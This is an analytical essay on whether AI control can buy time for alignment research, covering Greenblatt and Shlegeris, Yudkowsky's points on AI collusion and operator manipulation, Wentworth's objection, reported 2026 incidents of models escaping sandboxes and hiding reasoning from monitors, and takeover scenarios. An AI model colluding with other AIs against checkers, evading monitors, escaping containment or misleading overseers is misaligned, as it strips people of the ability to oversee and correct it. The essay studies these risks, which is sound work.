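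Some people expect a scheming AI to hold back more on safety research than on capability research, where clear measures make underperformance harder to hide. Others doubt this because a future superintelligence might be as dangerous to the scheming AI as to people, so the AI might want somebody to solve alignment.

### Useful, dangerous and still controllable

Greenblatt and Shlegeris don't expect control to work on every AI. Their case depends on the order in which AI systems reach three levels of capability:

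- **Very dangerous:** the system could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures.
- **Transformatively useful:** it could substantially reduce the risk from later systems, probably by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, perhaps 30.
- **Uncontrollable:** it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging the tests of them, that controlling it isn't feasible.

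They expect the first transformatively useful systems to be very dangerous, because being that useful and being that dangerous both require broad knowledge, planning and an understanding of the system's own situation. But they expect uncontrollable systems to come later. They therefore agree with Yudkowsky that an AI able to help this much would not be passively safe, but they think people could still get useful work from it.

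Safeguards would probably fail against an AI whose skill at hacking, persuasion, or manipulating scientific results or arguments was far beyond human level, meaning that it could do things a team of people couldn't do or understand even after months of work. Most other superhuman skills, such as playing Go, wouldn't be a threat. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought the dangerous skills were unlikely to far exceed an AI's general ability unless developers trained it especially hard on them.

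Hacking now looks like the most likely exception. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra models might reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI applies its strictest controls to Astra, but this evidence doesn't mean that Astra can do things no human team could.

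Control also needs AI models that developers can trust. When Greenblatt and Shlegeris wrote the essay, they were confident that GPT-4 wasn't scheming, mainly because it wasn't capable enough, so developers could use it to monitor stronger models. The further the strongest trusted model falls behind the strongest model in use, the less it will detect.

If a company builds stronger systems as fast as it can, the stage when its systems are both useful and controllable might last less than a year. The two researchers argue that the company may not gain much from rushing. In their example, safety measures take 3 months to set up, and the research needed to make all earlier human work obsolete would take 30 years at the old pace. An AI that speeds up research 30 times would finish in one year, or 15 months including the set-up. An AI that speeds it up 3,000 times would need only a few days, but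 the set-up would still take 3 months. The stronger AI therefore saves about a year but may be much more dangerous.

### Points 35 and 36

In a large research programme, AIs would have to do much of the checking. Some people hope that misaligned AIs with different aims would report each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the reasoning that such AIs would have no loyalty to each other, so people could put them in situations where each gains by siding with people.

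Yudkowsky rejects this in point 35 of the 2022 list on MIRI's website, arguing that sufficiently intelligent agents could make deals with each other. For example, an AI that designs tiny machines might commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves its dangerous design. If the checker could verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, both would gain by cooperating, and people would in effect face a single opponent. In the sabotage example, the checker's 10% chance of reporting each attempt would then fall to zero.

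Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences couldn't verify such a commitment, so this version of the argument doesn't apply to the systems that control is meant for. It also doesn't apply to a checker with no hidden aim. Some critics add that people have dismissed promising safeguards over concerns about AI collusion without stating their assumptions, and that such a sweeping dismissal needs something closer to a proof.

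But AIs may not need elaborate deals to cooperate. Two copies of a misaligned model might have the same goal, so one could approve the other's work without any promise in return. The problem may soon become more practical. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work before long, including defending against other models.

Point 36 is that confinement works only on relatively weak AIs, because human operators "are not secure systems". A superintelligence could manipulate them in ways they wouldn't understand even if they saw its strategy. Greenblatt and Shlegeris largely agree. They include persuasion among the skills that would defeat control, and say developers of much stronger systems will need alignment or another approach that doesn't depend on oversight by people and weaker AIs. The disagreement is about whether a "relatively weak" AI can be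 strong enough to greatly speed up alignment research.

### Wentworth's objection

The AI researcher John Wentworth objects that control deals with the wrong danger. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) starts from a simple picture in which the first transformative AI has roughly human-level ability and superintelligence comes later. The early system probably won't kill everyone, whether it schemes or not. Its most important job is to help people solve alignment for superintelligence, and Wentworth expects it to fail by producing plausible but wrong research. In this scenario, the AI company believes the research, builds a superintelligence and loses control of it.

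This can happen without any AI scheming, so control could work perfectly and still not prevent it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same kind of honest mistake. In one of Wentworth's variants, the AI finds clever arguments for whatever ideas the alignment team already likes. In another, someone examines the AI, correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, and takes this as a reason to believe its answers.

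A commenter illustrated Wentworth's view by assigning a 10% chance of catastrophe to the early system and a 99% chance to superintelligence. The 10% is within the 2% to 20% range that Wentworth considers sensible for successful scheming by early systems. With these numbers, humanity survives both stages with probability 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Perfect control would remove the first risk but raise the chance of survival only to 1%, whereas halving the second risk would raise it to about 45%.

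The comparison changes if superintelligence is less dangerous. If its risk is 20%, humanity survives with probability 72%, which rises to 80% with perfect control and to 81% if the risk from superintelligence is halved. Wentworth's argument therefore depends heavily on how likely people are to fail at the later stage. The commenter assumed that money buys similar improvements in the odds at both stages, and concluded that control and alignment both deserve billions of dollars even with the 99% figure.

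Shlegeris accepted that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control, but didn't think they justified giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He considers it robustly good to stop early scheming AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research. He wrote that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their real disagreement but hadn't debated it. Shlegeris thinks early AIs may well scheme and that scheming will be hard to fix, while Wentworth expects scheming to be either unlikely or relatively easy to fix.

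Wentworth's objection is a strong reason not to treat control as a solution, but a weaker reason to neglect it. Even if plausible but wrong research is the larger danger, a company that solves that problem still needs to know that its AI isn't planting errors on purpose. Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, although his group had mostly studied the simpler problem of preventing sudden catastrophes. He regards getting good research out of honest AIs as a separate problem.

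Another commenter pointed out that if companies could get useful work from misaligned AIs, they would also use it to build superintelligence. Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally wouldn't help alignment finish first. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to anything that gives developers more options, but acknowledged that the objection could still be right. Control helps here only if developers direct the extra labour towards safety or use it to justify a delay.

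### Evidence that a system is misaligned

Control could also produce evidence that persuades people to slow down. One commenter on Wentworth's essay thought that AIs between the first transformative systems and superintelligence might produce convincing evidence of the danger, and that people would be much more cautious if they believed it. Carlsmith thinks that if AI can't do enough alignment research to make superintelligence safe, its work could at least help show that.

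Another commenter worried about the opposite effect. If control prevents every small disaster, people may never become alarmed about misalignment, and may be unprepared for an AI strong enough to get past the safeguards. The seriousness of this risk depends partly on how companies respond, since a prevented disaster can still serve as a warning if the company reports it, but not if the company quietly corrects the model.

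A third commenter thought that using surveillance to force huge numbers of misaligned AIs to work might be a moral horror. A control researcher sympathised, but replied that the methods in question seem wrong only if it is bad to frustrate an AI's desire to take over.

### OpenAI's safeguards and the September pause

OpenAI combines alignment with control. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes four kinds of protection: aligning the model, running it in an isolated environment (a sandbox), blocking dangerous actions and monitoring what it does. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded from the break-in that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

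OpenAI used the two-week training pause that followed to strengthen its research environments, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. If a company takes this from a fixed computing budget, its agents can do about a sixth less work.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face break-in proved insufficient. On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption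 was wrong. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris distrust a low measured risk because of hidden flaws like this one. But the company could find the flaw, fix it and try again, which is how control is supposed to improve.

The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. So far, failures of containment have led to repairs and fairly short delays, not to a halt until alignment is solved. Catching an AI scheming might provoke a stronger reaction, but a company could also treat the scheming as another fault to fix.

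Containment is also looser where agents are most useful. Once OpenAI moves a model from research to internal use, staff can give it access to more of the internet, internal messages and the company's code. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring.

OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds new complexities.

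Outside groups will test some of OpenAI's assumptions. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is close to the test Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommend, and an outside group has less reason to want a reassuring answer.

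### Monitors and hidden reasoning

Anthropic's experience also suggests that misbehaving models can get past weak safeguards without scheming. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's break-ins by Claude models to both the models' misaligned behaviour and a failure of operational security. Control measures can therefore be useful even if Wentworth is right that early systems are unlikely to scheme.

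Monitoring may become harder just as developers need it more. Developers now catch many problems by reading a model's output and written reasoning. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, according to Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

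Part of the original case for control was that early systems could do little extended reasoning except in words that people could read. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected this to put these systems at a disadvantage. That part of the case is weaker for a model that can work out more of a plan without writing it down.

Lindsey's team is therefore focusing on research that could help within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already uses some of these tools in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Redwood Research was also cautious about such methods, because they may depend on hard-to-check assumptions about what scheming looks like inside a model.

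Developers could instead use stronger models only if they can still monitor them. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose monitorability as the main test for crossing the first of several capability limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant new algorithms before using them in training. This could keep models controllable for longer, but the company would sometimes have to give up an algorithm that made its models more capable.

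## Would this work stop other developers from building dangerous AI?

Even if AI-assisted research solves alignment for one company's models, and that company's safeguards hold until then, another company could still build a dangerous system a few months later. Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act rests largely on this problem.

### What one safe system leaves undone

In point 4 of the 2022 list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky says people can't just decide not to build AGI, because graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He says that over time, increasingly weak groups with a shrinking share of the world's computing power become able to build something lethal. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

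According to point 5, a developer also can't solve the problem by restricting its own AI to a harmless task, because that won't stop a less careful company from building a dangerous one.

Making one company's AI safe may do little to reduce the overall risk. In Yudkowsky's scenario, six developers soon have dangerous systems. If each has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a number invented for illustration, the chance that none of them does is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If the leader makes its system perfectly safe and nothing else changes, that chance rises only to 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

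Early critics of OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan noticed the same gap. OpenAI had explained how it would build an AI assistant for alignment research, but not how anyone would use a powerful aligned system to end the acute risk period. The critics added that OpenAI would have to do this before anyone else built an unaligned AGI, and that fear of less careful rivals would push it to go faster. In 2023 OpenAI promised to share its alignment results for use on other companies' models. This partly addresses the problem, but those companies wouldn't have to use the results.

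Christiano argues more fully in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that aligned AI systems can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly and use up the "free energy" that a rogue AI would need to grow. All of this takes time, so it matters how far ahead the careful developers are.

### How far behind are the others?

The best measurements are for open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each major open model, the engineer Sebastian Raschka measured how long before it became available a publicly released closed model had matched its score on a fixed benchmark index. The lag was mostly between two and six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed model it matched.

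Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average lag at three months on its own index. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimates 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, but its figure is in line with the others.

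These estimates may understate the lag. According to the newsletter Interconnects, a widely used benchmark index may no longer represent the frontier, which would make open models look closer than they are. But it says they will probably stay close in coding, which matters a great deal for both AI research and hacking. Raschka also measures the lag from the day a closed model goes on sale. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they haven't released, so the lag behind their internal systems is longer.

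Downloading a model is also much easier than running it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more AI chips for it. A small group that managed to run a few copies would be much less dangerous than a company running a hundred thousand. For now, this counts against the claim that widespread GPUs put lethal AI within everyone's reach, although Yudkowsky's point is about where the trend leads.

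A careful leader can wait only as long as its lead lasts. Suppose its next model would be dangerous, the remaining alignment research would take 12 months without AI's help, and the nearest careless rival is three months behind. AI then has to make that research at least four times as fast. The minimum speedup is six times with a two-month lead and two times with a six-month lead.

The lead may grow if AI speeds up the leader's research. If the leader moves twice as fast as its rival, the rival needs six months to cover what the leader did in three. But the leader keeps this advantage only while it uses AI to build more capable AI, which shortens the time until its own systems become dangerous.

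### Would rivals use the methods?

Faster alignment research protects people from other developers' systems only if those developers use the results. In the example of six developers, suppose a new method cuts each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 2%. If all six adopt it, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 89%. If one refuses, the chance falls to about 72%, and most of the remaining danger comes from that developer.

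Other developers are more likely to adopt a method that is cheap and improves their products. Training on human feedback spread easily because it turned language models into useful assistants. A method that only prevents rare disasters doesn't improve the product in this way. Monitoring already adds noticeably to OpenAI's computing costs, and some researchers expect any realistic solution to alignment to make a model somewhat less capable. The more capability a solution sacrifices, the more people have to rely on governments to stop unaligned systems from being built first.

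Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy published safety techniques and match responsible practices to attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

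The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's influence. It probably works better for practices that employees can see and care about than for expensive precautions inside a training run. In February 2026, Anthropic itself dropped its pledge to pause because competitors were going ahead. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field.

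Even if developers adopted this work, people who download an open-weight model could retrain it to remove whatever alignment its developer gave it, apparently without making it much less capable. A government could in principle forbid the release of dangerous weights, but it would meet resistance. When the White House suggested in July 2026 that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter opposing limits on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

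### If every AI obeyed its owner

Even aligning every AI might not remove the danger. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it gives people power they could easily use to create dangerous technologies, even if no AI ever goes rogue. He thinks much alignment work, though well intended, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

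Some researchers who think alignment may well be solvable have worked out how this could end badly:

1. Developers will probably align the first AGIs to follow instructions. This looks easier than giving an AI good values of its own, and the people in charge like having power.
2. If progress is gradual, no AGI will be strong enough to stop all the others cleanly. Its owner would have to hack rival projects and then watch the whole world for new ones. That could fail or start a nuclear war, so the owner may not dare to try.
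3. The number of people who control an AI that can improve itself therefore keeps growing.
4. Each of them has a reason to strike before somebody else does. Eventually one tells an AI to hide, improve itself and take over.

The danger depends heavily on how many such owners there are. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of giving the order. The chance that at least one gives it in a given year is about 0.9% with nine owners, the number of states that have nuclear weapons, and about 63% with a thousand.

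One objection is that steps 2 and 4 conflict. If the first attacker can defeat everyone else, a pivotal act should also be feasible, and if nobody can stop the others, the first attacker shouldn't win. Supporters reply that an attack can be possible but bloody, so responsible owners may keep delaying until someone less responsible acts. This mostly removes the contradiction, but the attacker would still need a large advantage over defenders who also have AI. Critics doubt this advantage exists in most fields, though they tend to make an exception for biological weapons.

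Another reply is that if it were obvious to any capable AI that a race would end in disaster, every owner's AI could explain this and help negotiate an agreement. That might work for a handful of governments, but it seems much less likely to work for thousands of owners, some of whom may want a disaster or not care about one.

### Leaving a rogue AI less to exploit

If aligned AI has already used up the free energy, meaning easily exploited resources such as insecure software and idle computers, this offers some protection even against developers who refuse to cooperate.

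Some researchers propose replacing the pivotal act with a similar idea, an AI defence system, meaning any arrangement that uses aligned AI to protect the world from unaligned AI. They dislike the term "pivotal act" because it carries many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments. A defence system could consist of many measures run by many organisations, and nobody needs to know its exact form in advance. But the aligned AI still has to be capable enough to defend against unaligned AI, which probably makes it capable enough to be dangerous if the alignment has failed.

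This works only if defenders act first and the owners of vulnerable systems install the repairs. They don't need to fix everything. Suppose defenders repair 99% of 1,000 serious weaknesses. A rogue AI can still break in through one of the remaining ten, but it may find it much harder to take over enough computers to build its successor. This protection is weaker against an AI that needs very few resources, such as one that could design a deadly virus and persuade someone to make it.

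The evidence from software security is mixed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model. Mozilla's developers publish security fixes for Firefox before users receive the update, and the model turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users install it. Finding weaknesses faster won't help much unless companies also deliver fixes faster.

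AI safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face was under attack in the summer of 2026, it asked leading closed models for help, but their guardrails blocked the requests, @IT reports. Hugging Face used an open GLM model instead. A company could avoid this problem by giving trusted defenders special access, but it would have to arrange that access before the attack.

Widespread AI defence would probably increase the time and resources needed for a takeover. It would help most if early rogue systems were only slightly more capable than the defenders, as Christiano expects. If a rogue system were far more capable than every aligned system, it might find weaknesses the defenders didn't know about.

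### Have demonstrations moved governments?

Christiano also hoped that AI systems could demonstrate the danger clearly enough to make governments and competitors hold back. But he thought the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way even if there were a consensus on the danger. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident.

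The events of 2026 are a partial test. American legislators from both parties proposed a number of bills, many of them after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several:

- The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".
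- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to be able to shut their systems down.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a permanent ban on developing and deploying superintelligence.

On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Two days later President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

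Later that month Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

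By the end of November, AI legislation in the United States had largely stalled. This may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, though the White House may be hostile to it.

Real incidents have changed what executives and many legislators say, but they haven't yet produced a law that would stop a dangerous training run. They are only a partial test of Christiano's idea, because they were accidents that did limited damage, and he had in mind convincing evidence of a much greater danger. But a frightening demonstration also shows how powerful the technology is, and a government might respond by trying harder to get it first. Trump has argued for milder rules on the grounds that China could catch up.

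Some of the strongest evidence may never reach governments. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026), Mills reported that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerously widening gap between AI's power and human control. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, the sources reportedly said, people had found the models difficult or impossible to control.

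Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that employees were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. If companies keep their most alarming models private, fewer people can misuse them, but outsiders also see less of the danger. Casar responded that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and both companies said they might slow their releases.

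The accounts are anonymous, and the reports don't include the test results. But the sources work at two competing companies, so if one company found a solution, the other's models could still be dangerous.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

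The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably. The signatories were asking for preparations that would make a slowdown possible, not for one to begin, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This made the letter easier to sign, but it also means the signatures don't show how many of them would support a slowdown now.

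In his November essay, Amodei went further and outlined a law based on five principles. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside groups would carry out mandatory tests.
- Evaluators inside the companies would have access similar to an employee's.
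- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety.

The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for the law. The difference illustrates the problem he wants the law to solve, since a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals. He welcomes voluntary commitments such as the White House accord, but warns that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public.

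An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres and act against companies that copy American models by training on their outputs. He hopes the resulting lead would give American companies room to be more careful.

Leading AI companies currently have little room to delay. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the 64-day gap between the best open model and the closed model it matched. One such wait wouldn't use up the whole lead, because companies could keep working with their older models, but repeating it for several generations might. Export controls could lengthen the lead, but they could make China less willing to join the safety cooperation that Amodei also wants.

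Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. According to Common Dreams's *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), AI safety experts argue that the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar still wants a ban. When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Representative Ro Khanna said Amodei had left out the most obvious step, a ban on self-improving AI. Khanna also wanted criminal penalties, according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026).

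Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. The argument about authoritarian states is strongest against a pause that only democracies observe, and much weaker against an agreement that China also keeps and both sides can verify, although nobody yet knows whether they could reach one.

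### A laboratory's power or a government's

Yudkowsky's alternative was for one developer to stop the others by force. Christiano objected, in his sixth disagreement with Yudkowsky, that states would rightly see a lab with that much power as a threat to their existence.

He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, how strongly and effectively governments would respond, and how toxic such a plan is. Preferring it to ordinary policy would require extreme confidence about how governments work, and he sees no sign that Yudkowsky knows enough to justify that confidence.

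Before a laboratory was ready to carry out a pivotal act, a government that learned of the plan could seize the laboratory, sabotage its computers or threaten the country that protected it. Rival developers would have a reason to hurry. The plan could therefore make the acute risk period more dangerous even if nobody carried out the act.

Yudkowsky's picture partly avoids this objection because the AI is so powerful that nobody could respond in time. This fits a world where one developer suddenly gets far ahead while other AI is still weak. If several companies and governments have comparable systems, trying to disable them all looks much more like starting a war. Current evidence favors the second situation, since the leading companies are close together and open models are a few months behind, but a sudden jump is still possible later.

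But ordinary policy may be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow-moving and writes that in only four years, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law that takes two years to pass and another year to enforce could take effect several generations of models too late.

Policy may also be too weak. Suppose governments limit training runs to a hundredth of the computing power needed to build a dangerous system today. If better algorithms cut the power needed by two thirds each year, the limit stops working after just over four years. This is why Yudkowsky wrote that restraint only delays the problem unless software progress stops as well. Governments can inspect large data centres, but they would find it much harder to stop people from thinking of better algorithms.

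MIRI's researchers now hope governments will act anyway, through the international halt that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. The proposal is an attempt to meet point 4's exception for a halt across the whole Earth. It also brings MIRI closer to Christiano's view that policy is more promising than a laboratory seizing power. But MIRI thinks a halt might last decades, and Christiano expects AI to help solve alignment much sooner than that.

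### How much depends on a slowdown?

A slowdown can reduce how much AI needs to speed up alignment research, and AI's help can shorten the slowdown needed. In the earlier example, a leader with 12 months of alignment work left and a three-month lead needed AI to make that work four times as fast. If all developers stopped advancing capabilities for six months, the leader would have nine months, and AI would need to speed up the work by only a third. Without help from AI, the halt would have to last nine months.

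Rules that halt AI development would have to let AI agents keep doing alignment research. A halt that also shut down these agents would give people time but take away much of the labour. Governments could instead stop companies from training stronger models while letting them use existing ones on alignment. They would need some way to check that the agents weren't also improving capabilities, which would be difficult because much of the work looks the same.

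A slowdown also doesn't have to meet the standard Yudkowsky set for a pivotal act. It doesn't require using a dangerous AI, and even a partial or temporary slowdown can help. But it has to include the nearest developer that won't use the safety methods. If that developer is three months behind and stays out of the agreement, the leader still has only a three-month lead, however many others sign.

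The need for a slowdown depends on how much alignment work is left. If AI agents could finish it within a careful company's lead, currently a few months, a slowdown would provide useful extra time. If they would take several years, longer than any company's lead, the plan would need a slowdown covering every serious developer as much as Yudkowsky's plan needed the pivotal act. Nobody knows how much alignment work remains, and many people who are trying to automate it now want the ability to slow down.

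A slowdown would not end the danger by itself either, because developers who ignored the new methods could still build a dangerous system once it was over. Governments would have to require the methods, or be ready to keep restricting developers who refused to use them, and aligned AI would have to protect people from any dangerous systems built despite the rules.
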